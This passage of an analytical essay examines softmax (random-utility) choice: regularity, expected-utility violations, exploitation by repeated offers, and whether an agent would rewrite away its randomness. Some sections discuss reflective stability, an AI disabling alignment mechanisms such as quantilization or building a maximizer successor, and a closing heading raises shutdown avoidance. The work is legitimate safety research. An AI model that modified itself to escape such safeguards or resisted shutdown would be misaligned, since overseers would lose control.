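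This agent always takes the box it expects to be worth the most. Given what it has learned, that box is worth 1.575 on average, and each of the other two is worth 0.71. When it gets the 0, it has made an error, but it was right to take that risk. It would need more information to always take the box that is actually best.

The table shows how three ways of choosing score by each of these standards. In the row for realized utility, the softmax agent uses its shocks to choose, and the other two ignore theirs. In the last row, the utilities belong to boxes the agent has to investigate.

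| What counts | Always the best option | Softmax | Even draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic utility | 2 | 1.575 | 1 |
| Realized utility | 2 | 2.41 | 1 |
| Systematic utility plus entropy | 2 | 2.41 | 2.10 |
| Systematic utility minus the cost of information | 0.90 | 1.31 | 1 |

Each entry in the last row is 1.10 less than the one above it, so a preference for spreading out choices and a penalty for using information lead to the same lottery.

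The two differ when the options don't look alike beforehand. The formula then includes a weight for each option, as in softmax with a base distribution. The weight is the probability that the agent chooses that option, averaged over everything it thinks possible, so it depends on the agent's beliefs and on the other options available. An agent that knows two buses are equally fast treats them as one option, so adding the second bus doesn't make it less likely to choose the car or the train. If it knows instead that exactly one of the buses is fast, it may devote all its attention to finding out which, and never take a train of middling speed.

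Regularity can fail because the weights can change with the menu. It fails in an example from Matějka and McKay when the probability of rain is 25% and information costs 0.5 per unit.

| Option | Payoff if dry | Payoff if rain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | −3 |

With only options 1 and 2 available, the forecast isn't worth checking, and the agent always takes option 2. Adding option 3 makes the weather matter more, so the agent checks the forecast carefully. When it learns that rain is coming, it may as well take option 1. The probability of option 1 rises from 0 to 25%, which no random utility model allows. Unlike the quantilizer's violation, this one doesn't harm the agent, because it results from a sensible decision to learn more.

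### Options that the agent can't compare

An agent may also choose at random because its preferences don't single out one option. In *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) distinguish an indifferent agent, which finds the options equally good, from an indecisive one, which can't rank them.

Suppose someone always prefers a week in Rome plus $50 to the same week without the money, but chooses at random between a week in the mountains and either version of Rome. Indifference can't explain this, because if the mountains were exactly as good as both versions of Rome, the two versions would be equally good and the $50 would make no difference. The person can't compare the mountains with Rome, and $50 isn't enough to change that. They have given up only completeness. They never take an option when something they consider better is available,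 so their random choices aren't dominated either.

Ok and Tserenjigmid turn each explanation into a test of choice probabilities. Behavior passes the test for indifference if there is a complete ranking under which the options chosen with positive probability from each menu are exactly the ones tied for best. In the test for indecision, the ranking may be incomplete, and the options chosen with positive probability must be exactly the ones that nothing on the menu beats.

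Softmax trivially passes both tests because it gives every option on every menu some chance, so a ranking that ties all the options fits its choices. Ok and Tserenjigmid warn that passing doesn't establish the explanation being tested, and give the example of an agent that picks one option over another 99% of the time. It is more natural to suppose that this agent has a preference and occasionally slips.

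Their third test is for *experimentation*, in which the agent knows which option it likes best but sometimes tries others, choosing worse ones less often. Softmax passes this test too, with the options ranked *a*, *b*, *c* from best to worst. So the same choice probabilities are consistent with one ranking in which the agent loses nothing by taking *c* and another in which *c* is its worst option.

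Indifference and indecision can each explain which options the agent might take, but neither explains why the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. That requires a further rule for choosing among them. If *a* and *c* are incomparable, the utilities 2 and 0 measure only how often the agent takes each option, not how good it is.

### Which observations would help

An agent that follows softmax perfectly on every menu could be acting on passing tastes, making errors, enjoying randomness or limiting the effort it puts into choosing carefully. If all the options look alike to it beforehand, it could also be limiting how much information it gathers. More data of the same kind will not rule out any of these explanations, so telling them apart requires other kinds of observation.

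One test is to take an agent that splits its choices evenly between two options and raise the utility of one by 0.01. An indifferent agent should now take the better option every time. An indecisive agent might not react at all. A softmax agent at temperature 1 takes it 50.25% of the time. This gradual response is evidence against indifference, but it fits equally well whether the shocks are tastes or errors. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) explains that telling indifference from indecision is a research problem of its own when preferences may be incomplete.

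Varying how long the agent has to think gives better evidence about whether the shocks are errors. In the model of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, the temperature falls as the agent gets more time, and with unlimited time the agent always takes the best option. If extra time lowers the temperature from 1 to 0.5, the agent's probability of choosing *a* rises from 66.5% to 86.7%. An agent that likes randomness has no reason to change in this way. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a passing mood could also fade while the agent thinks.

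Repeating the choice shows whether the shocks last. Suppose agents choose *b* 24.5% of the time. If those choices reflect lasting tastes, an agent that takes *b* will take it again when asked a minute later, so agents will choose *b* twice in a row up to 24.5% of the time. With fresh shocks each time, that happens only 6% of the time. If repeated choices are independent, that rules out McFadden's population of people with fixed tastes, but not tastes that change from one moment to the next, errors, or deliberate randomizing. Frick and colleagues identify finer patterns that distinguish an agent gradually learning its fixed tastes from one whose tastes change slowly.

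They also show how persistent tastes can mislead an analyst. In one of their examples, 30% of parents at one elementary school choose a private after-school center, compared with 20% at another school, although parents at the first school have an extra program to choose from. The parents chose the schools, so this apparent violation of regularity may only reflect different tastes in the two groups. Tests that compare choices across menus are valid only if the way an agent came to face each menu is unrelated to its shocks.

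Choices *between* menus are the most direct evidence of whether an agent values its shocks. Suppose the softmax agent can have *c* deleted before it chooses. If it values its shocks, it should refuse, because deletion lowers its expected realized utility from 2.41 to 2.31, but if it regards them as errors, it should accept, because deletion raises its average utility without the shocks from 1.575 to 1.731. The offer also distinguishes two interpretations of the entropy term. Deletion lowers the payoff by 0.09 for an agent that enjoys spreading its choices across options. It raises the payoff by 0.31 for an agent that can draw evenly without effort but needs effort to be precise, because that agent has one fewer option to avoid. Fudenberg and colleagues note that ordinary choice data can't show whether an agent prefers larger or smaller menus, so an experimenter has to make the offer.

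We can test for deliberate randomization by offering the agent a choice among *a*, *b* and a fair coin flip between them. If the shocks attach to *a* and *b* themselves, then whatever the shocks are, the coin flip is worth the average of the two realized utilities, so it can't beat the better option. An agent that pays extra for the coin flip wants the randomness itself. If an agent would instead pay to have its randomness removed, it regards that randomness as error, at least in part.

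These tests only work on an agent that can make choices about its own menus, time or randomness. A sampler that only turns scores into a token makes no such choices, so we can't tell from its behavior whether its shocks are tastes or mistakes.

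## Is a softmax chooser an expected-utility maximizer when outcomes are uncertain?

If the random shocks are read as real preferences, softmax doesn't choose dominated options. But under von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, an expected-utility maximizer's utility for a gamble must also be the probability-weighted average of its utilities for the possible outcomes. With softmax, the utilities produced by each draw of the shocks don't have this form.

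### A coin flip that beats both of its outcomes

Let *x* and *y* be two outcomes with equal systematic utility, such as two equally good vacations, and let *m* be a fair coin flip between them. Since *m* has the same expected utility as *x* and *y*, a softmax chooser picks each of the three with probability 1/3 at any temperature. Whenever it picks *m*, the realized utility of *m* is higher than that of either *x* or *y*.

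No expected-utility function can rank *m*, a coin flip between *x* and *y*, above both *x* and *y*, because the expected utility of *m* is the average of their utilities. The independence axiom also rules out this ranking. Under that axiom, mixing the same option into both sides of a comparison, with the same probability, can't reverse the comparison. If the agent finds *x* at least as good as *y*, mixing *x* half and half into both sides leaves *x* on one side and turns the other into *m*, so *x* must be at least as good as *m*. If the agent prefers *y* to *x* instead, the same argument puts *y* above *m*.

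Draws that put *m* last fail for the same reason. The remaining third of draws, with *m* in the middle, pass only because the menu is so short. We can add two more gambles, one that gives *x* with probability 75% and one with probability 25%. An expected-utility maximizer that isn't indifferent must then rank all five options by their chance of *x*, from high to low or from low to high. Softmax produces each of the 120 possible orders equally often, so it produces one of those two in one draw out of 60. With ten such options, it does so about once in 1.8 million draws. More generally, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) state in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* that when every gamble gets its own independent shock, the realized utilities violate the independence axiom with probability one.

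The example also works when *x* and *y* are not equally good. In the menu with utilities 2, 1 and 0, let *b* be a coin flip between *a* and *c*. At temperature 1, *b* comes first in 24.5% of draws and last in another 24.5%, so almost half of the draws give a ranking that no expected-utility maximizer could have.

So softmax doesn't fit the theorem under either reading of the shocks. If the shocks are part of the agent's preferences, the agent always acts on its preferences, but they violate independence. If the shocks are errors, its preferences have the expected-utility form, but it often fails to act on them.

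A softmax agent can't be randomizing for the reason modeled in *Deliberately Stochastic*. *Deliberately Stochastic* models an agent with stable preferences over gambles that randomizes because it prefers a mixture to any single option. Such an agent necessarily violates regularity, which softmax obeys. Suppose *m* is a gamble that gives *x* or *y* with equal probability. Choosing evenly among *x*, *m* and *y* then gives *x* half the time and *y* half the time, and so does always choosing *m*. An agent that cares only about how likely each outcome is would be indifferent between these two policies. The agent that values entropy prefers the first, because it values spreading its choices over the options on the menu even when that doesn't change the probability of any outcome.

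### Shocks on gambles and shocks on outcomes

Softmax puts a separate shock on each gamble. A modeler could instead put shocks on the outcomes and give each gamble the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' shocks. If the shock to *x* is 1 and the shock to *y* is −0.4, the coin flip between them, *m*, gets 0.3. Every draw then gives an expected-utility function. The agent takes *x* half the time, *y* half the time and *m* never, because the utility of *m* always falls between those of *x* and *y*. Similarly, when *b* is a coin flip between *a* and *c*, and *a* and *c* get independent Gumbel shocks at temperature 1, the agent chooses *a* 88.1% of the time, *c* 11.9% of the time and *b* never.

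This is still a random utility model, but its shocks are correlated across gambles, as they were for the two buses. It gives the same choice probabilities as softmax when every option is a sure outcome. A program that uses the Gumbel-max trick to choose among actions with uncertain results attaches its shocks to the actions rather than the outcomes.

In a *random expected utility* model, the agent draws an expected-utility function at random and maximizes it. Gul and Pesendorfer proved in *Random expected utility* (2006) that choice probabilities fit such a model if and only if they meet four conditions. Mixture continuity requires that small changes in the proportions of a mixture don't make the choice probabilities jump. Monotonicity is the same condition as regularity. Extremeness requires that the agent never choose a gamble that is itself a mixture of other options on the menu. Linearity,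 a version of the independence axiom for choice probabilities, requires that the probabilities stay the same when the same gamble is mixed into every option in the same proportion.

Softmax is monotone but not extreme, meaning that it sometimes chooses a mixture of other options on the menu. If a menu contains *x*, *y* and 98 different mixtures of the two, all with the same expected utility, softmax chooses a mixture 98% of the time.

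Softmax also violates linearity. Suppose A is a sure outcome worth 3, and B is a 50% chance of an outcome worth 4 and otherwise nothing, which is worth 0. A's expected utility is higher by 1, so softmax at temperature 1 chooses A 73.1% of the time. If every prize becomes ten times less likely, A becomes C, a 10% chance of the outcome worth 3, and B becomes D, a 5% chance of the outcome worth 4. The difference in expected utility shrinks to 0.1 while the shocks stay the same size, so softmax chooses C only 52.5% of the time. Under random expected utility, any randomly drawn utility function that ranks A above B also ranks C above D, so the two percentages would be equal.

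Human choices often shift in the same direction. Many people choose a sure prize over a larger risky one, but choose the larger prize when both are unlikely. This *common ratio effect* is a version of the paradox that the economist Maurice Allais raised against expected utility in 1953. If a softmax agent makes the two choices above independently, it takes A and D 34.7% of the time and the opposite combination, B and C, 14.1% of the time. An experimenter could easily but wrongly conclude that the agent has a special liking for certainty.

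To avoid this mistake, Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend looking only at which option the agent chooses more than half the time. Softmax passes that test because its more frequent choice from any pair is the one with the higher systematic expected utility, so it favors A over B and C over D. In 41% of 143 experiments on people, by contrast, the majority choices showed the common ratio effect, and in 7% they showed the reverse. Independent shocks around one expected-utility function can't explain majority choices that switch in this way.

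### Taking the worse ticket

Suppose an agent's utility equals the number of dollars it wins. At temperature 1, softmax chooses a sure $0.50 over a sure $1 with probability $1/(1+e^{0.5})$, or 0.378. It is equally likely to give up the sure dollar for a coin flip between a dollar and nothing. If it must choose between two raffle tickets for the same $1 prize, one with a 50% chance of winning and the other with 49%, it chooses the worse ticket 49.75% of the time.

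The better ticket *stochastically dominates* the worse one, meaning it is at least as likely to reach any given sum, and more likely to reach some sum. Anyone who prefers more money to less should take it, however cautious or reckless they are.

Random expected utility rules out such choices if every utility function that the agent might draw rises with money. Independent Gumbel shocks on the outcomes "$0.50" and "$1" would violate this condition, because they would sometimes rank the smaller sum higher, as softmax does. A modeler can avoid this by randomizing only the agent's attitude to risk, so that the agent always prefers more money to less.

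### More risk-averse agents that take more risks

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, found a stranger consequence, which they published in final form in 2018. Their example offers $5 for sure or a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. The gamble is worth $6.90 on average, so an agent that doesn't mind risk prefers it, and a sufficiently risk-averse agent prefers the $5. To describe attitudes to risk, they use a standard formula in which a sum of *w* dollars has utility

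$$u(w) = \frac{w^{1-r}}{1-r}$$

where a higher *r* means more risk aversion (at *r* = 1, the utility is log *w*). The agent is indifferent when *r* is about 0.19.

The table gives the probability of taking the gamble. One column uses softmax at temperature 1. The other adds the shock to the agent's risk aversion, *r*. The agent draws *r* from a logistic distribution centered on its usual value and then maximizes expected utility.

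| Risk aversion *r* | Softmax | Shocks on *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.01 |

Under softmax, the probability of choosing the gamble falls until *r* reaches 0.75 and then rises again. An agent with *r* = 5 values the gamble no more than a sure $1.03, but 44% of the time chooses it over $5. This happens because the formula brings the utilities closer together as *r* rises, while the shocks stay the same size. The utility of $5 exceeds the gamble's expected utility by 1.27 when *r* is 0.75, but by only 0.22 when *r* is 5. Without shocks, the smaller difference wouldn't matter, because multiplying a utility function by a positive number doesn't change which option is best.

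This makes it hard to estimate risk aversion from choices. Someone who takes the gamble 24.5% of the time could have an *r* of about 0.5 or about 1.15. Apesteguia and Ballester reanalyzed an experiment with 253 subjects and estimated an average *r* of 0.66 with the standard model and 0.75 with shocks on *r*. For the most risk-averse subjects, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87.

Letting the size of the shocks differ between people doesn't fix this, as Sung and Wincelberg (2026) show in *Risk Aversion Reversals*. Their example uses normal shocks and two people, Anne with *r* = 0.8 and Bob with *r* = 0.3, and gives Anne smaller shocks. Offered $8 for sure or a coin flip between $4 and $12, Anne, who is more risk-averse, takes the safe option 60% of the time and Bob 57%. When all the sums triple, Anne takes it 62% of the time and Bob 65%. Tripling the sums multiplies the differences in Bob's utilities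 by 2.16 but the differences in Anne's by only 1.25, so it reduces the shocks' influence on Bob's choices much more than on Anne's.

Sung and Wincelberg prove that with this utility formula some reversal of this kind must occur, even if the size of the shocks varies from menu to menu, as long as it varies continuously. The reversals depend on the utility formula as well as the shocks, since they also find families of utility functions that avoid reversals, including mixtures of two functions of the standard type. Buchanan and Foster, who estimate the risk aversion of language models, avoid the problem by choosing a utility formula that is linear in the risk-aversion parameter. Changing the utility function doesn't solve the problem with the coin flip, because *m* is chosen a third of the time under any function that gives *x* and *y* equal utilities.

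### Does the choice itself belong to the outcome?

Violating independence isn't obviously irrational. According to *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, the standard objection to the axiom is that its most straightforward version conflicts with some preferences that seem rational, including Allais's. An example that *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* traces to Peter Diamond (1967) and Mark Machina (1989) is even closer to the softmax case. A parent with two children and one indivisible treat would rather toss a coin than hand the treat to either child. The parent therefore ranks *m* above both *x* and *y*, and has a good reason to.

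A defender of expected utility can reply that the example describes the outcomes in too little detail. A child who gets the treat after a fair toss is in a different situation from a child who gets it because the parent chose that child. If the outcomes include this difference, the coin flip is no longer a mixture of *x* and *y*, and the parent's preference doesn't conflict with the axiom.

The same reply works for softmax. We can treat "*x*, reached by choosing *m*" as a different outcome from "*x*, reached by choosing *x*", and add *m*'s shock to the utility of every outcome reached through *m*. If *x* and *y* have systematic utility 0 and the shock to *m* is 1.2, then both outcomes reached through *m* have utility 1.2. Their average is also 1.2, which equals the realized utility of *m*. We can do this for every gamble on every draw, so each draw gives an expected-utility function.

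After the redescription, the independence axiom no longer restricts the agent's preferences among the options on the menu, because it links only gambles that share outcomes and no two of these options share any. Under the original description, if the agent found *x* at least as good as *y*, it had to find *x* at least as good as *m*. Now its utilities for *x* and *y* imply nothing about *m*. An ordinary expected-utility function over three prizes consists of three numbers, which determine how the agent ranks every gamble over those prizes, whereas the redescribed function needs a separate number for every gamble.

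A popular answer to the Allais paradox is that winning nothing after turning down a sure prize brings regret, so it is a different outcome from winning nothing on a long shot. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, object that the axiom then holds only vacuously, and quote Howard Raiffa's 1968 remark that "no longer is zero the same as zero". They think a successful redescription would let the axiom imply the puzzling choice instead of merely permitting it. The softmax agent's choice of *m* can't meet that standard, because it follows only from the shock that *m* happened to get.

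Philosophers have proposed limits on redescription. John Broome would distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. The parent's coin toss plausibly meets this condition, since fairness is a reason to care how a child got the treat, but a shock from a random number generator doesn't. Another proposal, which Lara Buchak draws from work by James Dreier, would distinguish outcomes only if the agent actually prefers one to the other. Baccelli and Mongin find this the most defensible of the limits they survey, though hard to apply. Applying it to softmax requires deciding whether the shocks are preferences or errors, which choice probabilities can't settle.

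Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, rejects all such limits on redescribing outcomes. Suppose an agent would pay to get *x* instead of *y*, although rationality requires indifference between them. Schwarz says the agent's utility function should record this desire, and that the desire is at fault, not how the agent acts on it. On this view, a utility function covers everything the agent ultimately cares about, and Schwarz accepts that any behavior then fits expected utility. Schwarz considers the disagreement largely verbal, because economists want to predict what consumers do, while philosophers want a general account of how to act on one's goals.

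Schwarz's usage is consistent, and it makes the softmax agent an expected-utility maximizer on every draw. But it can't support the argument that made expected utility seem important for AI. That argument was supposed to show that a capable agent's choices among gambles must fit together, so that someone who learned how it values a few outcomes could predict its choices among many combinations of them. Someone who knew the softmax agent's realized utilities for *x* and *y* still couldn't predict whether it would take the coin flip.

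## Can repeated offers exploit a softmax chooser, and would it remove its own randomness?

The money pumps described earlier require a cycle of preferences. Softmax has no such cycle, but a dealer can still drain a softmax chooser's money by repeating the same offer.

Suppose a softmax agent holds one of two equally good items, *x* and *y*, and a dealer offers to swap it for the other for a fee that lowers the agent's utility by 0.1. Keeping the item is worth 0 and swapping is worth −0.1, so at temperature 1 the agent swaps with probability $1/(1+e^{0.1})$, or about 0.475. The dealer then repeats the offer for whichever item the agent now holds. After 100 offers, the agent has on average swapped about 47.5 times and lost about 4.75 units of utility to fees, and it holds an item as good as the one it started with.

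A dealer who knows the temperature can do better by choosing the fee that maximizes average income. A higher fee brings in more per swap but leads to fewer swaps. At a temperature of 1, the best fee is about 1.28. The agent pays it 21.8% of the time, so the dealer earns about 27.8 on average over 100 offers. The best fee and the resulting income are both proportional to the temperature, so at a temperature of 0.1 the dealer can average at most 2.8 over 100 offers.

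*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) calls an agent exploitable if someone can offer it a series of trades that guarantees it will lose something it values. The softmax agent technically isn't exploitable by this definition, because it might refuse every offer. But with a fee of 0.1, the chance that it refuses all 100 offers is about 1 in 10<sup>28</sup>.

Bales examines the argument that advanced AI will be too competent to be exploitable. A near-certain loss counts against a system's competence as much as a guaranteed one, so the argument, if it works, should also apply to the swaps. Bales doesn't think it works. Harris's summary of the paper lists three claims that Bales rejects: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding it means maximizing expected utility, and that we can predict what expected-utility maximizers will do.

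### What the agent gets for its fees

If the shocks are errors, the agent gets nothing, and the 4.75 is a pure loss.

If the shocks are part of what the agent wants, each offer lets it choose between two items with fresh shocks. The log-sum value of that choice is $\log(1+e^{-0.1})$, or 0.644, whereas keeping an item without choosing would average 0. After 100 offers, the agent is therefore ahead by 64.4 on average, after fees. Even at a fee of 1.28, which earns the dealer the most on average, each offer is worth 0.25 to the agent.

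This calculation assumes that the agent enjoys the item before it draws the next shocks. Let *x* and *y* be two films, one of which the agent watches every evening. Paying 0.1 to change tonight's film is sensible if the agent is in the mood for the other one. Suppose instead that *x* and *y* are tickets to two concerts on the same night next month, and the dealer calls 100 times before then. The agent's first 99 choices satisfy moods that will have passed by the concert, and it pays 4.70 in fees for them. If its mood at the last offer lasts until the concert, it gains 0.644 from that offer and ends up 4.06 worse off than if it had refused every time.

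An agent with foresight would avoid this exploitation. In the main model of Frick and colleagues, shocks affect only current consumption, and the agent values a future menu by the average utility of the best option it expects to find there. Both tickets lead to the same future choices, so the current shocks give it no reason to pay for either, and it refuses every offer before the last. If an agent accepts 47.5% of the early offers, it may lack foresight, or its shocks may be errors. The shocks may also attach to the act of swapping, in which case the agent gets their utility when it decides, regardless of the concert.

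A simpler offer distinguishes shocks to items from shocks to actions. The dealer asks the agent to pay 0.1 for nothing. Accepting and refusing both leave the agent with the same item, so it always refuses if its shocks attach to items. A sampler that adds a separate Gumbel shock to each available action pays 47.5% of the time, as it did for the swap.

### Shocks that the agent keeps

If the agent instead draws its shocks once and keeps them, it still accepts the first offer with probability 0.475, because *y*'s shock must exceed *x*'s by more than the fee. After accepting, it will never swap back, since that would require *x*'s shock to exceed *y*'s. If it refuses, it will refuse the same offer every time. The agent is a consistent utility maximizer whose tastes came from a random draw, so the dealer can collect at most one fee of 0.1, and gets 0.0475 on average.

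In intermediate cases, the agent keeps its shocks from one offer to the next with probability α and otherwise redraws them all. After the first offer, it swaps only if it has redrawn them, so at α = 0.9 it makes about 5.2 swaps in 100 offers and pays 0.52.

| Shocks | When the agent enjoys the item | Average fees over 100 offers | Net gain over refusing every offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, redrawn each time | Any time | 4.75 | −4.75 |
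| Tastes, redrawn each time | After every offer | 4.75 | +64.4 |
| Tastes, redrawn each time | Once, after the last offer | 4.75 | −4.06 |
| Tastes, drawn once and kept | Once, after the last offer | 0.05 | +0.64 |

A programmer could give a sampler kept shocks by computing each option's shock from its name, so that the same option always gets the same number. This would protect the sampler from the dealer but change how the randomness affects safety. If *c* is a hack, every agent with redrawn shocks takes it from the menu of *a*, *b* and *c* 9% of the time, whereas with kept shocks 9% of agents take it every time and the rest never do.

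### How repeated choices reveal which case holds

An agent that keeps its shocks is as likely to accept the first offer as one that redraws them. After accepting once, an agent that redraws its shocks accepts again 47.5% of the time, while one that keeps them never does.

*Dynamic random utility*, the model that Frick and colleagues study, generalizes this comparison. The agent's utilities follow a random process that may be as persistent or as changeable as one likes, and on each occasion the agent takes the option that is best at that moment. The probability that it takes *j* from the second menu, after taking *i* from the first, is

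$$P(j \mid i) = \Pr(j \text{ is best on the second menu} \mid i \text{ was best on the first})$$

The first choice matters only as evidence about the agent's utilities. Someone who voted Republican in 2016 is more likely to do so in 2020 because political tastes last, even if the act of voting didn't change those tastes. When the shocks are independent across occasions, past choices don't help predict later ones.

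The model allows any amount of persistence but still rules out some behavior. In an example from Frick and colleagues, 80% of shoppers buy brand *x* and 20% buy *y*. Next time, 90% of those who bought *x* buy it again, and 60% of those who bought *y* switch to *x*. Suppose a third brand, *z*, had also been on the shelf the first time, and 5% of shoppers had bought it, all of whom would otherwise have bought *y*. The buyers of *x* are then the same people as before, so 90% of them must choose *x* again. The remaining *y* buyers and the *z* buyers may differ from each other, but together 60% of them must still choose *x*. In the example, 65% of the remaining *y* buyers and 45% of the *z* buyers do so, for a weighted average of 60%. If seeing *z* had changed what the buyers of *x* did later, no dynamic random utility model would fit.

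The in-between agent, which keeps its shocks with probability α, also appears in this work. Frick and colleagues assume that the agent's utilities move among finitely many possibilities according to fixed transition probabilities. They ask when choosing an option once always makes the agent at least as likely to choose it again as if it had chosen something else, on the same menu or any smaller one. Under a technical condition on the utilities, this holds exactly when a single number α describes all the persistence. On a repeated menu,

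$$P(i \text{ again} \mid i) = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,P(i)$$

An observer can solve this for α. If an agent chooses *b* 24.5% of the time overall but 62% of the time right after choosing it, α is about 0.5.

Real choosers may fit neither extreme. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked people the same questions several times in a row and told them the questions would be repeated. A large majority still varied their answers. Fixed tastes can't explain this, and it would be odd for tastes to change between a question and its immediate repetition, so errors or deliberate randomizing look more likely. Consumption can also change tastes, as when someone tires of a film after watching it. Turansick shows in *Random Utility, Repeated Choice, and Consumption Dependence* that such a person can choose rationally every time and still produce pooled choices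 that no random utility model fits.

### Paying to remove the shocks, or to keep them

Suppose someone offers to rewrite the agent so that it always takes the option with the highest systematic utility. Ke (2018), in *Rational expectation of mistakes and a measure of error-proneness*, values a menu by the average realized utility of the agent's choice if the shocks are tastes, and by the choice's average systematic utility if they are mistakes. For *a*, *b* and *c* at temperature 1, the first value is 2.41 and the second is 1.575. The rewritten agent would get 2.

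On the error reading, the agent should pay up to 0.425 per choice for the rewrite. On the preference reading, it should demand at least 0.41 per choice to accept the rewrite. The two amounts happen to be close at this temperature, but not at others.

| Temperature | Would pay to remove errors | Would demand to give up tastes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.149 | 0.071 |
| 1 | 0.425 | 0.408 |
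| 2 | 0.680 | 1.361 |
| 10 | 0.933 | 10.02 |

The middle column can't exceed 1, because even an agent that picks at random averages 1. The last column has no upper limit, because larger shocks give a chooser more to gain.

Ke also points out that if the shocks are mistakes, improving an option can hurt the agent. Raising the utility of *c*, the worst option, from 0 to 0.5 lowers the agent's average utility from 1.575 to 1.558, because the agent then chooses *c* more often when it should choose *a*. An agent that understood its own errors would therefore pay a small amount to prevent the improvement.

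An agent can understand its errors and still be unable to avoid them. Ke gives the example of an investor who knows how often they invest badly and how much it costs them, but keeps doing it. In Ke's model, the agent makes the same kind of mistake when it chooses between menus. Accepting the rewrite means choosing a menu with only *a* on it, worth 2, over the full menu, worth 1.575. A softmax agent at temperature 1 accepts only 60% of the time if the rewrite affects one later choice, and 98.6% of the time if it affects ten. But once rewritten, the agent has no reason to go back and no longer makes random mistakes, so the change is permanent. If each offer affects one later choice, there is about a 1% chance that the agent is still random after five offers.

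An agent that values its shocks has a similar problem if shocks also affect its decision about the rewrite. With ten later choices at stake, it gives up 4.08 by accepting, so it accepts only 1.7% of the time. But if the offer is repeated 100 times on the same terms, the chance that it accepts at least once is 81%. To keep its randomness for long, the agent would have to decide about the rewrite without shocks.

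### Would the randomness survive in a more capable agent?

In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if, when it can build a successor or change its own code, it builds only successors that think the same way in that respect. A satisficer isn't reflectively stable because it might build a maximizer, a tendency named in the title of the essay *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) describes the design problem as finding alignment mechanisms that an AI wouldn't disable if it could, and notes that the language models of the time didn't obviously have such problems.

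The standard case against randomizing is that a smarter agent with access to its own code will remove the draws it considers inferior. This argument is strong on the error reading, because a more capable agent is better at noticing and fixing its mistakes. It might not even need to rewrite its code. If the errors arise because gathering information takes effort, the temperature falls by itself as less effort is needed. On the preference reading, greater capability creates no such pressure, because a smarter agent would be better at getting what it wants, and it wants the shocks.

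*infrafunctions and robust optimization* states the standard objection and then argues, without appealing to tastes, that randomness can survive any increase in intelligence. The agent believes that its utility function is a corrupted copy of the true one, that it can never repair this copy, and that the average size of the error, under a base distribution of actions, is below some bound. The agent then picks the lottery with the best worst case.

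If four options have scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, the base distribution is uniform, and the average error is at most 0.5, then the most harmful error falls entirely on one option and lowers its true utility by 2.

| Policy | Average score | Largest possible loss from the error | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always *a* | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| *a* or *b*, evenly | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| *a*, *b* or *c*, evenly | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
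| All four, evenly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The second policy is the quantilizer with *q* = 1/2, and no other lottery has a better guarantee. If this agent rewrote itself to always take *a*, its guarantee would fall from 0.5 to 0, so it has a reason to keep its randomness. The post also proves that the agent can update its beliefs without ever coming to prefer a different objective. However, each update depends on what the agent would have done in situations that never arose.

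The post's author doesn't know what kind of uncertainty would lead to softmax. One answer comes from the cautious agent of Fudenberg and colleagues, who plays against "Nature". This agent follows softmax at temperature 1 if Nature may add to the scores any bonuses $v_i$ that satisfy $\sum_i \exp(-v_i) \le 1$. Softmax then guarantees an average of 2.41 on the menu of *a*, *b* and *c*, while always taking *a* guarantees only 2, so this agent would also demand 0.41 to give up its randomness, although it has no shocks. But it must believe that the bonuses of *b* and *c* grow without limit as *a*'s bonus approaches zero, and it is hard to think of evidence that would make anyone believe this about a score.

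The quantilizer's belief is easier to defend, but the conclusion depends heavily on the bound. A commenter on the post objects that assuming the bound hides most of the difficulty. If the bound holds, an ordinary quantilizer that chooses a single policy at the start is already stable, since any policy that builds a disastrous maximizer must have a tiny base probability, but it is hard to know that the bound holds. The bound also must not fall too far. In the example, an agent that learned enough about its errors to lower the bound from 0.5 to below 0.25 would do best by always taking *a*. The post avoids this by assuming that the corruption can't be fixed, but a more capable agent may have good reason to doubt that.

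Limited memory is another reason to keep some randomness. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, accepts that randomizing never strictly helps an agent that can compute expected utilities and carry out any plan, but shows that it can help one with a finite memory, even if thinking takes no time or effort. Suppose a coin lands heads either 99% or 90% of the time, with both equally likely beforehand, and the agent can remember only its current guess. The best deterministic rule is to guess 99% until the first tails and 90% from then on. It is right 68% of the time after 100 flips, but hardly better than chance after 500, because by then tails has almost certainly come up either way. If the agent instead returns to guessing 99% with a probability of about 3% whenever it sees heads, it no longer gets stuck on 90%, and it is right about 77% of the time, however long the sequence.

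Icard also discusses opponents who can predict the agent. A goalkeeper who always dives to the side that looks best will lose to a kicker who can work out which side that is. Zollman is more skeptical and concludes in *On the normative status of mixed strategies* (2020) that it is hard to make sense of choosing at random without accepting some difficult consequences.

Agents with these reasons would keep their randomness after reflecting on it, because it gets them more of what they already want. But neither reason applies to the agent that faces the dealer. It knows that the two items are equally good and that swapping costs 0.1, so it doesn't need to remember anything. If it refuses every offer, the dealer can't exploit it, even by predicting it perfectly.

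## Does a softmax agent keep its options open and avoid shutdown?

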